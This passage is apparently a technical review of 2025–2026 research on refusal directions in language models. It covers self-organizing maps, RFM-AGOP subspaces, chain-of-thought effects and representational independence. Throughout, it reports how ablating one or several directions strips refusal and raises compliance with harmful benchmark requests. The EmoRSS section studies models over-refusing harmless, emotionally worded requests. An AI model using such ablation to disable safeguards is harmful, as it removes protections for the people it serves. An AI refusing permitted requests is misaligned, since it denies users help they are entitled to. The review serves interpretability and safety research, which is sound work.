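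The low similarity may reflect differences in topic more than differences in refusal. One of Winninger's pairs contrasts a question about making a bomb with one about making a website. The difference between their activations includes the difference in topic, and averaging over a cluster about explosives does not cancel it. Averages over small clusters are also noisier, which lowers the similarity further. Winninger notes that the method may not cover the whole refusal cone and that the experiment did not check for damage to harmless tasks.

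### Self-organizing maps

Piras and colleagues group harmful prompts by their activations. They use a self-organizing map (SOM), which is a grid of points in activation space. The points are called neurons, although they are not part of the language model. Each training step picks a harmful prompt at random, finds the neuron closest to its activation, and moves that neuron a small part of the way towards that activation. The neuron's neighbours on the grid also move, but less. After many steps, the neurons are spread over the region where the activations of harmful prompts lie, each near the average of the activations around it.

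With one neuron, the map reduces to the DIM calculation. The only neuron is always the closest, so every prompt moves it. For example, given the two harmful activations from the first section, (4, 5, 1) and (6, 3, 3), a neuron that moved all the way to the first and then halfway to the second would end at their mean, (5, 4, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean, (2, 0, 2), gives the same DIM vector as before, (3, 4, 0). Piras and colleagues prove that with a small fixed step the neuron also approaches the mean, up to an error that shrinks with the step size.

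The researchers trained one map per model on 4,000 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, using the activation at the last token before the reply. Each map is a 4 by 4 grid of neurons, and subtracting the mean activation for harmless prompts from each neuron gives 16 candidate directions. They used a single mean for harmless prompts because those activations were more uniform.

### Removing two to seven directions

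Piras and colleagues used an automated search to select subsets of two to seven of the 16 directions in eight models. The search tried many subsets and kept the one with the highest ASR on separate validation prompts. They then tested the selected subsets on 159 HarmBench requests. One model, Mistral 7B-RR, has a defence that diverts its activations when it processes harmful content. The table gives ASRs in per cent.

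| Model | Unmodified | One DIM direction | One RDO direction | Two SOM directions | Best result for two to seven (number removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 59.1 (7) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 (6) |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 88.1 (5) |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 91.8 (6) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 93.7 (5) |
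| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 96.0 (7) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 (6) |
| Mistral 7B-RR | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 25.8 (5) |

The best SOM subset beats both single directions in every model. Most of the gain comes from the first few directions. Only Llama-2 7B keeps improving substantially beyond three, and in Mistral 7B-RR the rate falls from 25.8% with five directions to 18.3% with seven.

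#### The single-direction results

Some of the largest gains are over surprisingly weak single-direction results. On Llama-3 8B, the ASR here was 15.1% with a DIM direction and 32.1% with an RDO direction, while Wollschläger and colleagues reached about 80% with either. They used different prompts and a different judge, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Token position may be part of the explanation. Arditi and colleagues searched every template token between the instruction and the reply, while Piras and colleagues used only the last. For ablation in Llama-3 8B, Joad and colleagues selected a direction from the token that ends the user's turn, four tokens before the last. The two SOM directions may therefore have made up for a poor choice of position.

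Other figures suggest further differences in set-up. The unmodified Qwen 7B and 14B answered 43.4% and 45.6% of the requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues had measured 7.0% and 9.5% on HarmBench. In Qwen 14B, RDO left the ASR almost unchanged, so that run seems to have failed. Piras and colleagues also say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 7B with one direction removed. In the 2024 experiments, leaving out that model's system prompt raised that rate to 79.9%, which is higher than the rate achieved by removing seven SOM directions with the prompt in place.

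#### Whether the search favours larger sets

The DIM direction is a plain average, whereas the SOM subsets are the best ones a search found. There are 120 ways to choose two directions from 16 and 11,440 ways to choose seven, and the search tried more candidates for larger sets. The best of a larger pool would tend to score higher even if adding directions made no difference on average. Testing on new prompts removes the part of this advantage that comes from lucky validation scores, but a larger pool can also contain sets that really are better.

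The headline figures have a second, smaller bias because each is the highest of six scores on the test prompts, one for each set size. With 159 prompts, an ASR of 90% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so picking the highest score could easily add a point or two.

The most useful missing number is the ASR of the best single direction among the 16, which would separate the effect of choosing a better direction from the effect of removing more directions. On Gemma 2 9B, one RDO direction reached 91.8%, about the same as two SOM directions, so a better choice of direction could explain nearly all of the improvement over DIM. This fits *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), which reports that one dimension is enough to control refusals that stem from safety training, and that several distinct directions do so about equally well.

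Llama-2 7B is harder to explain this way. If any of its 16 directions had worked well alone, a pair containing it should have worked too, but the best pair the search found reached only 7.5%. The rate rose to 25.8% with three directions, 45.9% with four and 59.1% with seven. A larger pool of candidates seems unlikely to produce such a rise by itself. General damage to the model is also an unlikely cause, since Winninger's later paper found that removing up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in two larger Qwen3 models. At least with its system prompt in place, suppressing refusal in Llama-2 7B seems to require removing several directions.

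### Why the directions are similar

The SOM directions are mostly similar to one another and to the DIM direction. In Qwen 2.5 3B, most cosine similarities are close to 1. In Llama-3 8B, a few pairs have similarities as low as 0.17, and in Mistral 7B-RR a few pairs are almost orthogonal. Piras and colleagues argue that this challenges the use of orthonormal bases, which might discard meaningful directions just because they overlap.

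However, the method itself makes the directions similar. Each one is a neuron minus the same harmless mean, so it consists of a shared part, the DIM vector, and a part of its own, the neuron's offset from the harmful mean. Let the shared part have length D and the offsets length s, and suppose the offsets are at right angles to each other and to the DIM vector. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then

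cos = D² / (D² + s²)

In Llama-2 7B, the harmful and harmless means are 8.82 apart (D), and harmful activations lie 5.85 from their own mean on average (s), so the formula gives 0.69. Neurons are local averages, so they usually lie closer to the mean than individual prompts do, which would raise this value. One would therefore expect high similarity from almost any harmful prompts that lie far enough from the harmless ones.

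The results therefore do not contradict the refusal cones, since subtracting a common mean makes the SOM directions more similar, while RCO requires its basis vectors to be orthogonal. The angles between directions also hardly matter if the aim is to remove several of them completely, because any subspace they span has an orthonormal basis.

### Whether harmful prompts form a manifold

A manifold here is a curved surface with few dimensions inside a much larger space. Piras and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. They propose that refusal has a similar structure and that neighbouring directions represent its different aspects.

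The maps do not establish this. In all the models shown, the 16 neurons cover the dense parts of the harmful activations well, but they would also spread out over a round cloud with no structure. The grid adds little, because with the settings Piras and colleagues used, a neighbouring neuron moves less than half a percent as far as the closest one. The map therefore works almost like k-means, a standard clustering method that has no grid. Better evidence would be an estimate of how many dimensions the activations fill, or a path on the supposed surface along which refusal changes in a regular way.

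Piras and colleagues also measured how ablation changes the harmful activations. In Llama-2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the activations' average distance from their own mean from 5.85 to 1.25, and the distance between the harmful and harmless means from 8.82 to 2.18. The other models showed the same trend. This confirms that the directions carry much of the variation among harmful prompts. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, though, because the directions run from the harmless mean to different parts of the harmful activations, so projecting them out brings the two means closer together and reduces the spread.

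As the number of ablated directions increased from zero to seven, the spread of the harmful activations correlated negatively with the ASR, with coefficients between −0.83 and −0.98 depending on the model. Each correlation is calculated from seven points, and one of them, the unmodified model, can produce most of the correlation because it has a large spread and a low ASR. In Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, the spread fell from 8.03 with two directions removed to 4.59 with seven, while the ASR rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

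### Removing similar directions one after another

Piras and colleagues project out their directions one after another. For similar directions, this is not the same as removing the subspace they span. For example, the unit vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.9, 0.436) have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Projecting out a and then b from an activation at (5, 2) leaves about (-0.78, 1.62), while removing the subspace they span leaves (0, 0).

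| Removed | What remains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | (−0.78, 1.62) | 1.80 |
| b, then a | (0, −0.34) | 0.34 |
| the plane that a and b span | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing a leaves (0, 2). This remainder is about 64° from b, so removing b shortens it by only a tenth and puts back some of the component along a. Starting with b works much better for this activation. The order matters, and Piras and colleagues' search counts each ordering of a set as a separate candidate.

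The difference is smaller in practice than in this example because the sequence is repeated after every layer. At a cosine of 0.9, the part that remains after a is removed shrinks to 90% of its length after one application of the sequence, 73% after two and 48% after four. But each layer also adds new content to the plane, and the sequence has been applied to that content only once when the next layer reads it.

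A third direction close to the first two could therefore help by clearing up what they left behind, even if it added almost nothing new to the subspace. A success rate that rises up to seven directions does not show that refusal has seven dimensions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a method for training models to develop additional refusal directions, avoids this ambiguity. It builds an orthonormal basis for all the directions found so far, puts the basis vectors in the columns of a matrix Q, and removes the whole span at once:

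x′ = x − QQᵀx

Repeating the SOM experiment with this formula would show how many of the seven directions still contribute.

### Topics of harm or facets of refusal

The maps are trained on harmful prompts, whether or not the model refuses them, so their clusters could reflect the topics of the requests rather than different aspects of refusal. Removing directions that encode topics could still stop the model from refusing if it no longer detected that a request concerned weapons or fraud.

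The distinction is plausible because models appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the template resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

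They then computed a DIM direction at each position. In Llama-2 7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction produced a refusal rate of 94%, and adding the refusal direction produced 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

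Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two directions by appending a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction seems to make it decline without changing that assessment.

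The comparison has two limitations. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all tokens because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. Steering towards refusal might also make "No" more likely regardless of the question. Still, *Minionese* supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal, reporting that in several less widely used languages, a probe could still detect harmfulness under conditions where the model often complied.

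Zhao and colleagues also computed both directions for separate categories of harm. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, while the average for the refusal direction was 0.89. Subtracting this harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of every prompt in that category to harmless, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time.

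This supports Piras and colleagues to some extent, because they read activations at the last template token, where topic seems to matter less, but topic may still have an effect there. Under the same assumptions as before, the cosine similarity formula implies that changing the topic shifts the harmful mean at the end of the template by about 35% of the distance to the harmless mean, compared with about 82% at the end of the instruction.

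Piras and colleagues grouped the SORRY-Bench prompts in two ways, with a 2 by 2 map and by the dataset's four broad categories, such as hate speech and unqualified advice. They then computed a silhouette score for each grouping, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. The map's groups scored 0.408 and the categories scored −0.168. The map was bound to score higher because it forms its groups by distance, but the negative score shows that the four categories overlap heavily in activation space. The map's clusters are therefore unlikely to match those categories.

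The 16 clusters could still correspond to narrower topics, such as the dataset's 45 subcategories, or to the wording of the requests. Counting the subcategories and styles of wording in each cluster could test this.

If the clusters do reflect facets of refusal, they can include only those that harmful requests bring out, because the map was trained only on harmful prompts. It had no examples of the model refusing requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for safety refusals grouped together, apart from the directions for those other refusals.

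Piras and colleagues report only ablations, so none of the 16 directions has yet passed the addition test for mediating refusal. Adding them one at a time to harmless prompts would also help to interpret them. If they represent facets of refusal, different directions should make the model decline in different ways or for different reasons. If they represent topics of harm, one direction should make the model treat a harmless request as if it concerned drugs, and another as if it concerned hacking. The model's answer to Zhao and colleagues' question should then also change to "Certainly".

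## 2026: removing several directions at once in reasoning models

Piras and colleagues removed several directions together but did not test whether adding them makes a model refuse. Winninger tested both removal and addition in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, a July 2026 workshop paper on five Qwen models. Four of them are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In Qwen3 8B, removing one direction gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, and removing five gave 73%. Winninger concludes that refusal in larger models occupies several dimensions. That may be right, but the same increase would occur if refusal used only one direction and the first estimate of it was inaccurate. Also, most of the five directions do not make the model refuse when added.

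### Reading directions off a non-linear classifier

A linear probe scores an activation x as w · x + b, so its score changes only when x's component along the single direction w changes. A non-linear classifier can be sensitive to different directions at different points. Winninger's method fits such a classifier to the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, then finds the directions that most affect its score.

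At each training prompt, one takes the gradient g, which lists how steeply the score changes with each coordinate of the activation. Multiplying g by its own transpose gives a matrix, the outer product, and averaging these matrices over all prompts gives

M = average of g gᵀ

This matrix, M, is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a tool that *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces to a 1989 statistics paper. For any unit direction v, the number vᵀMv is the average squared slope of the score along v. The first eigenvector of M is the direction where this average is largest, and each later eigenvector is the direction where it is largest among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues are the averages along these directions.

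For a linear probe, g equals w at every prompt, so M = wwᵀ has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The either-or toy model from the first section refuses whenever either of the first two coordinates exceeds 3.5. Suppose a classifier for it has the gradient (2, 0, 0) at half of the prompts, where the first coordinate decides, and (0, 1, 0) at the other half. The only non-zero entries of the outer products are 4 and 1, and averaging gives an M with 2, 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal. Its eigenvectors include b₁ = (1, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 2, and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.5. These two directions correspond to the two detectors, which a linear probe would have mixed into one direction.

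Outer products also keep opposite gradients from cancelling. The gradients (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) average to zero, but their outer products are the same. But the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so Winninger points each one towards refusal by checking whether activations with a larger component along it tend to come from harmful prompts.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) had already used this method on language models in *Aggregate and conquer*. They fed several eigenvectors per layer into detectors for concepts such as harmfulness and hallucination, but steered with only the first. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also steers with only the first. Winninger's contribution is to remove several eigenvectors at once.

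The classifier in both studies is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It scores a new activation by its distance from each training activation, and after each round it uses M to redefine distance:

distance² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

With the M above, two activations that differ by 1 in the first coordinate are 1.41 apart. A difference of 1 in the second coordinate puts them 0.71 apart, and a difference in the third doesn't affect the distance. The method then refits the classifier with these distances, which gives a new M. Because the procedure never runs gradients through the language model, it takes seconds, while Refusal Cone Optimization (RCO) takes hours.

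### Where the search can look

With the redefined distance, every gradient of the new classifier equals M times some vector, so it can only point in directions that M already contains. Winninger noticed this when starting the search from a linear probe. Since wwᵀ contains only the direction w, the search could never find a second one. The solution was to start from a mixture of wwᵀ and the few directions in which the training activations vary most.

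By the same argument, the search stays within the space spanned by these starting directions, which has about a dozen dimensions. Beaglehole and colleagues don't have this limit because they start from the identity matrix, which covers every direction. Because of this limit, the secondary directions in Winninger's version are mixtures of the probe and the main directions along which the prompts' activations vary. The training prompts are split roughly equally among English, French, Chinese and Japanese, so some of that variation is probably due to language.

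A second concern is that the classifier's labels separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, not refused prompts from answered ones. Winninger writes that the top eigenvectors are the directions along which the classifier's score, and "therefore the refusal decision", varies fastest. But Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at least in part. Winninger also argues for a non-linear method on the grounds that linear probes scored far worse on the varied multilingual prompts than on a narrower, mostly English set. That result reflects how easily one can read harmfulness from the activations, and it would hold even if the model's decision to refuse followed a single direction.

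Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering. Suppose that moving from one class to the other means adding (5, 1), but the first coordinate varies widely within both classes. A classifier would rely mainly on the second coordinate, which separates the classes cleanly, while steering would mostly require changing the first. They describe why detection directions so often work for steering as a fundamental open problem.

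### Removing one, three and five directions

Winninger edited each model's weights to remove one, three or five directions and measured the ASR on HarmBench with two judge models. The comparison includes DIM, RCO and the earlier method of clustering prompts by topic. The table gives ASRs in per cent.

| Model | Unmodified | DIM, one direction | RCO: one / three / five | Clusters: one / three / five | RFM: one / three / five |
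|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 / 72 / 72 | 62 / 74 / 74 | 77 / 75 / 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 / 78 / 79 | 75 / 79 / 79 | 73 / 72 / 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 / 56 / 56 | 45 / 63 / 91 | 52 / 83 / 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 2 / 22 / 37 | 20 / 62 / 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | not tested | 0 / 9 / 12 | 6 / 17 / 19 |

The paper's strongest evidence that refusal has several dimensions comes from Qwen3 8B. No single direction from any of the four methods exceeded 23%, while five RFM directions together reached 73%, a difference far too large to be noise.

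Winninger states that the ASR rises monotonically with the number of directions removed. In the table, however, it fell slightly between one and three directions in two models (from 77% to 75% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 73% to 72% in Qwen3 1.7B). Both dips are within the reported margins of error, so the second and third directions appear to have made no difference there. The later jumps of more than 20 points are harder to explain, because they come from the fourth and fifth directions, to which the classifier is least sensitive.

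The edit also removes these directions least. Winninger removes the first direction completely and each of the others in proportion to its eigenvalue, to limit damage to the model. In the example above, the second eigenvalue is a quarter of the first, so the edit would remove all of the first coordinate but only a quarter of the second. The harmful activation (5, 5, 1) would become (0, 3.75, 1), and the either-or model would still refuse. Projecting out the whole span, as in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, would leave (0, 0, 1), and the model would answer. Removing five directions with this weighting is therefore a weaker intervention than projecting out all five, and the weighting could explain part of the failure on Qwen3 14B.

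#### What the RCO results suggest

In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing five directions from a refusal cone together gave an attack success rate of 72%, compared with 67% for removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues tested single directions but not this kind of joint removal. If each direction controlled a separate part of refusal, removing all five should have raised the rate much more. The directions appear to be largely redundant, as different ways of switching off the same mechanism.

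RCO's lower figures on Qwen3 8B may be partly due to how Winninger ran it. RCO's targets were the first words of a refusal or an agreement, but Qwen3 normally begins its chain of thought with "Okay" whether it goes on to refuse or comply. Winninger therefore turned the chain of thought off while searching for the cone. If the chain of thought was on during the tests, RCO's directions were found in one mode and tested in another. The other three methods did not depend on the model's first word.

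### Several directions or one badly aimed

If refusal had backups, ASR would rise as more directions were removed. It could also rise if refusal depended on a single direction that the method had located only roughly. For example, suppose refusal depends on the component along c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the method returns v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0). Removing v₁ removes only 36% of the component along c, because the share removed is the squared cosine similarity between v₁ and c. Removing both v₁ and v₂ removes all of it. An experimenter would find that removing one direction fails and removing two succeeds, even though removing c alone would have been enough.

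There is good reason to suspect that the single directions were poorly chosen. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), ablating one DIM direction in Qwen3 14B gave an ASR of 91% on JailbreakBench, and adding it left only 1% of harmless instructions answered. Winninger's DIM direction gave an ASR of 6% in the same model. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 85 points. The way they chose the direction probably matters more. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* compared many layers and token positions by their effect on refusal. Winninger used only the last token and chose layers by how accurately a classifier could separate the prompts there, a procedure the paper calls "extremely basic". Piras and colleagues also used only the last token, and their results with one direction were surprisingly weak too.

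Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in higher-dimensional subspaces. Within the Qwen3 family, removing one DIM direction becomes less effective as model size increases, falling from 80% in the smallest model to 6% in the largest. But Wollschläger and colleagues found the opposite trend in the older Qwen 2.5 family. Qwen3 14B is also weak evidence for many dimensions, because removing five directions hardly worked either. More than five might need to be removed, or the method might have missed the right ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cautions that a multi-dimensional representation doesn't establish that several directions must be removed, and finds that newer models are not uniformly more resistant.

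Searching for the best single direction inside the five-dimensional subspace could distinguish between the two explanations. If ablating that direction worked as well as ablating all five, the extra directions would have helped only by compensating for error in the first.

#### What the chain of thought changes

Reasoning models may resist single-direction ablation because they can arrive at a refusal in the chain of thought, which then becomes part of the context for the answer. This explanation doesn't depend on how many dimensions refusal occupies.

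Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers for each chain. In all four models they studied, including Qwen3 8B, answers from the same chain varied much less in whether they complied than answers from different chains for the same prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine whether a model complied. Ablating one direction made all four models comply more with harmful requests, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of the original value, so the single directions available for these models seem less specific to refusal.

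In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured the role of the chain of thought more directly in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered it away from refusal along one DIM direction.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| none | original | 0% |
| yes | original, kept fixed | 39% |
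| yes | removed | 70% |
| yes | written anew under steering | 94% |
| none | taken from the steered run | 48% |

Removing the same direction looked inadequate or almost completely effective depending on whether the model wrote its chain of thought with the direction removed. An experimenter who saw only the 39% might have looked for more directions, when the remaining refusal was in the chain of thought. However, Yang and colleagues studied only one model, and their explanation does not fit Winninger's results very well. Winninger edited the weights permanently, so the models wrote their chains of thought with the direction already removed, as in the 94% condition, yet Qwen3 8B and 14B still refused nearly everything. Badly aimed directions remain the more likely explanation for those two models, unless their refusal is organised differently from that of the Llama model.

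### The controls

Removing random directions left refusal in Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged, which rules out the possibility that any small disturbance stops these models from refusing. But this control is weak, because ten random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3 8B carry on average about 0.2% of an activation's squared length, whereas the RFM directions come from a space chosen partly because activations vary a lot there. Ponkshe and colleagues found that leading directions have large effects on behaviour whatever they encode, so a fairer control would draw random directions from the same dozen dimensions as the RFM directions.

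In Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised the ASR from 22% to 45%. Such a small edit should have had little effect, which suggests that refusal in this model is fragile. Part of the ASR's rise to 94% under RFM may therefore have little to do with which directions were removed.

In another test, Winninger removed only the later eigenvectors and left the first in place. The ASR dropped considerably, which is consistent with one dominant direction and weaker ones alongside it. But if Winninger kept the same weights, this test only partly removed the later directions, so they may look less important than they are.

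The larger models mostly kept their general ability. Qwen3 8B kept its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, even after several removals. Qwen3 14B lost some of its score, which Winninger cannot yet explain. The edit to that model damaged something other than refusal and left refusal almost intact, which is another sign that the directions did not capture refusal.

### Directions that suppress refusal but do not induce it

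Winninger also added each of the five eigenvectors, one at a time, to the activations of Qwen3 8B on harmless prompts. The first made the model refuse. The second produced some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth produced no refusals at any strength. The last three directions therefore fail the addition test and do not mediate refusal, even though removing them along with the first two helps suppress it.

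Wollschläger and colleagues had found the opposite in their cones, where inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. This difference is less surprising given that RCO trains every direction in the cone to induce refusal when added, while the RFM procedure does not.

The asymmetry could also arise if the first direction, v₁, is poorly aligned with the controlling direction. Suppose their squared cosine similarity is 0.5, and the other four directions share the remaining 0.5 equally. Each of the four then has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the controlling direction. Removing all four together removes the half that v₁ missed, but adding one of them has only about 35% of the effect of adding the controlling direction at the same length. Matching that effect would take nearly three times the strength, and the model may start to produce nonsense before reaching it.

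A simpler possible cause is that the direction was added with the wrong sign. Winninger chooses the sign from a correlation, which is close to zero when harmful prompts lie on both sides of the harmless ones along the direction. Such a direction can still help a non-linear classifier, but adding it with the wrong sign could have no effect or even reduce refusal. Repeating the test with both signs would show whether this is the cause. Winninger leaves open whether the asymmetry comes from an implementation mistake or from a misunderstanding of the subspace's shape.

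### How far the results reach

All five models are from the Qwen family, and a single author ran the experiments on one laptop, with the models' weights compressed to fit. The two judges disagreed on 16% of answers. That is too little to explain the rise from 20% to 73% in Qwen3 8B, but it is larger than the 13-point gain in Qwen3 14B (from 6% to 19%) and RCO's five-point gain in Qwen 2.5 7B. HarmBench also supplied some of the prompts behind the training data, so the test prompts may not have been entirely new.

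Winninger also did not compare the subspaces themselves, though this would take little extra work. One can take an orthonormal basis for each five-dimensional subspace, add up the squared dot products between vectors from the two bases, and divide by 5. The result is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for orthogonal ones, and about 0.001 for two random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions. A score of 0.5 between the RFM subspace and the RCO cone would mean that the two methods had largely found the same thing, while a score near 0.001 would mean that refusal depends on more directions than either method found.

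### A refusal subspace built from features

Three months later, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, built a refusal subspace for the opposite purpose, to stop models from refusing harmless requests. They had noticed that models refuse more of these requests when the user sounds upset. Starting a harmless request with a sentence about feeling anxious, rather than a calm sentence, raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B.

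They trained a linear probe to distinguish requests the model refused from requests it answered, a contrast closer to refusal than Winninger's. They then selected the 32 sparse autoencoder features whose directions were most closely aligned with the probe's direction or its opposite. Those 32 directions span the refusal subspace.

To test it, they projected the probe direction onto the subspace and steered with the projected vector. The table shows the percentage of calmly worded harmless requests refused when they added or subtracted each vector at the same strength.

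| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B: added / subtracted | Qwen3 8B: added / subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Random direction | 15.6 / 11.5 | 8.9 / 8.3 |
| Random subspace | 17.7 / 11.5 | 9.4 / 7.7 |
| Probe direction | 24.0 / 6.3 | 8.9 / 8.3 |
| Probe direction, projected onto the refusal subspace | 32.8 / 3.9 | 11.7 / 3.1 |

The projected direction works in both senses and outperforms the original probe direction in both models. In Qwen3 8B, the probe direction does no better than a random one. For complete answers, Miao and colleagues' statement that both the direction and the subspace causally control refusal therefore holds only in Llama. Even the projected direction has an effect of only a few percentage points in Qwen, on a test set where the standard error is about two points.

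A probe can pick up anything that happens to separate the training prompts. Projecting it onto recognisable features seems to improve it by discarding some of these incidental differences. But the projected vector is still one direction, so the experiment shows that the subspace contains a better refusal direction than the probe, but not whether it contains a second. The number 32 is a setting of the method and does not measure how many refusal directions there are. Because the features were chosen for their alignment with the probe, the method would also tend to miss a refusal direction orthogonal to it.

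To reduce over-refusal of emotional requests, Miao and colleagues measured the average change in the 32 features when a calm request becomes an emotional one, then subtracted that change as a single vector. At its original size, the vector lowered over-refusal by 2.6 points in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen. Multiplying it by 20 in Llama and 10 in Qwen lowered over-refusal to 7.3% in both models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen, which also lost 3.5 points on MMLU. Miao and colleagues warn that the amplified results do not measure how much of refusal the features account for.

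At matched strength, steering Llama along the single refusal direction lowered over-refusal only to 17.2%. Miao and colleagues conclude that a single global direction cannot capture the shift that emotion causes, but their own vector is also a single direction, fixed in advance and the same for every prompt. The comparison supports the narrower claim that emotional wording pushes the model towards refusal along a somewhat different direction from the one that best separates refused requests from answered ones. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have different average directions.

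Subtracting the whole emotional shift, without restricting it to the 32 features, reduced over-refusal in Llama to 1.6%, the lowest figure for any variant. But it also reduced the model's MMLU score from 58.4% to 24.1%, about the same as guessing among four answers.

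## 2025 to 2026: whether many directions mean many mechanisms

A model can have several refusal directions because it has several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone, or because several directions control the same mechanism. Most results so far fit either account. To decide between them, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether ablating one direction disturbs another, and they concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. A year later, Joad and colleagues compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal and concluded that steering along any of them works like a single control knob.

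### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

At any one layer, ablating a direction leaves the components orthogonal to it unchanged, so orthogonality looks like a sign that two directions work independently.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. Using RDO, their gradient-descent search, they found a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the DIM direction. They then ablated one of the two directions on 128 harmful instructions and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the other direction at each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other's expression in later layers.

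This can happen because later layers compute new content from what the ablation leaves. Suppose a layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, so that (5, 5, 1) becomes (5, 7.5, 1). If an experimenter ablates b₁ = (1, 0, 0) before that layer, the layer receives (0, 5, 1) and adds nothing. The component along b₂ = (0, 1, 0) is then 5 instead of 7.5, even though b₁ and b₂ are orthogonal.

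Park, Choe and Veitch argued in 2024 that the ordinary dot product is not the right guide to whether two concepts are causally separate. They propose an inner product under which separable concepts are orthogonal. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the fact behind their argument, that one can apply an invertible map to a model's final activations and a matching map to its word vectors without changing any output probability. For example, replace every activation (x, y) with (x + y, y) and every word vector (a, b) with (a, b − a). Their dot product is still ax + by, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

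How much this matters depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. Angles are meaningful if representations count as the same only when they differ by a rotation, but not if they can differ by any invertible map. There is some reason to favour the ordinary dot product in the middle layers, where refusal directions lie, because the normalisation step before each block depends on an activation's ordinary length. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that independent directions in Park and colleagues' experiments were almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense. So independent directions may well tend to be orthogonal, but finding that two directions are orthogonal does not show that they are independent.

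### Representational independence

The stricter condition that Wollschläger and colleagues propose compares a normal run of the model with a run under ablation. Two directions a and b are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer ℓ in the set,

cos(x_ℓ, a) = cos(x_ℓ with b ablated, a)

cos(x_ℓ, b) = cos(x_ℓ with a ablated, b)

Here "x_ℓ with b ablated" is the activation at layer ℓ after b is removed at that layer and all earlier ones. The test therefore includes any influence that passes through the layers in between. In the example above, b₁ and b₂ fail the test because removing b₁ lowers the expression of b₂ in later layers.

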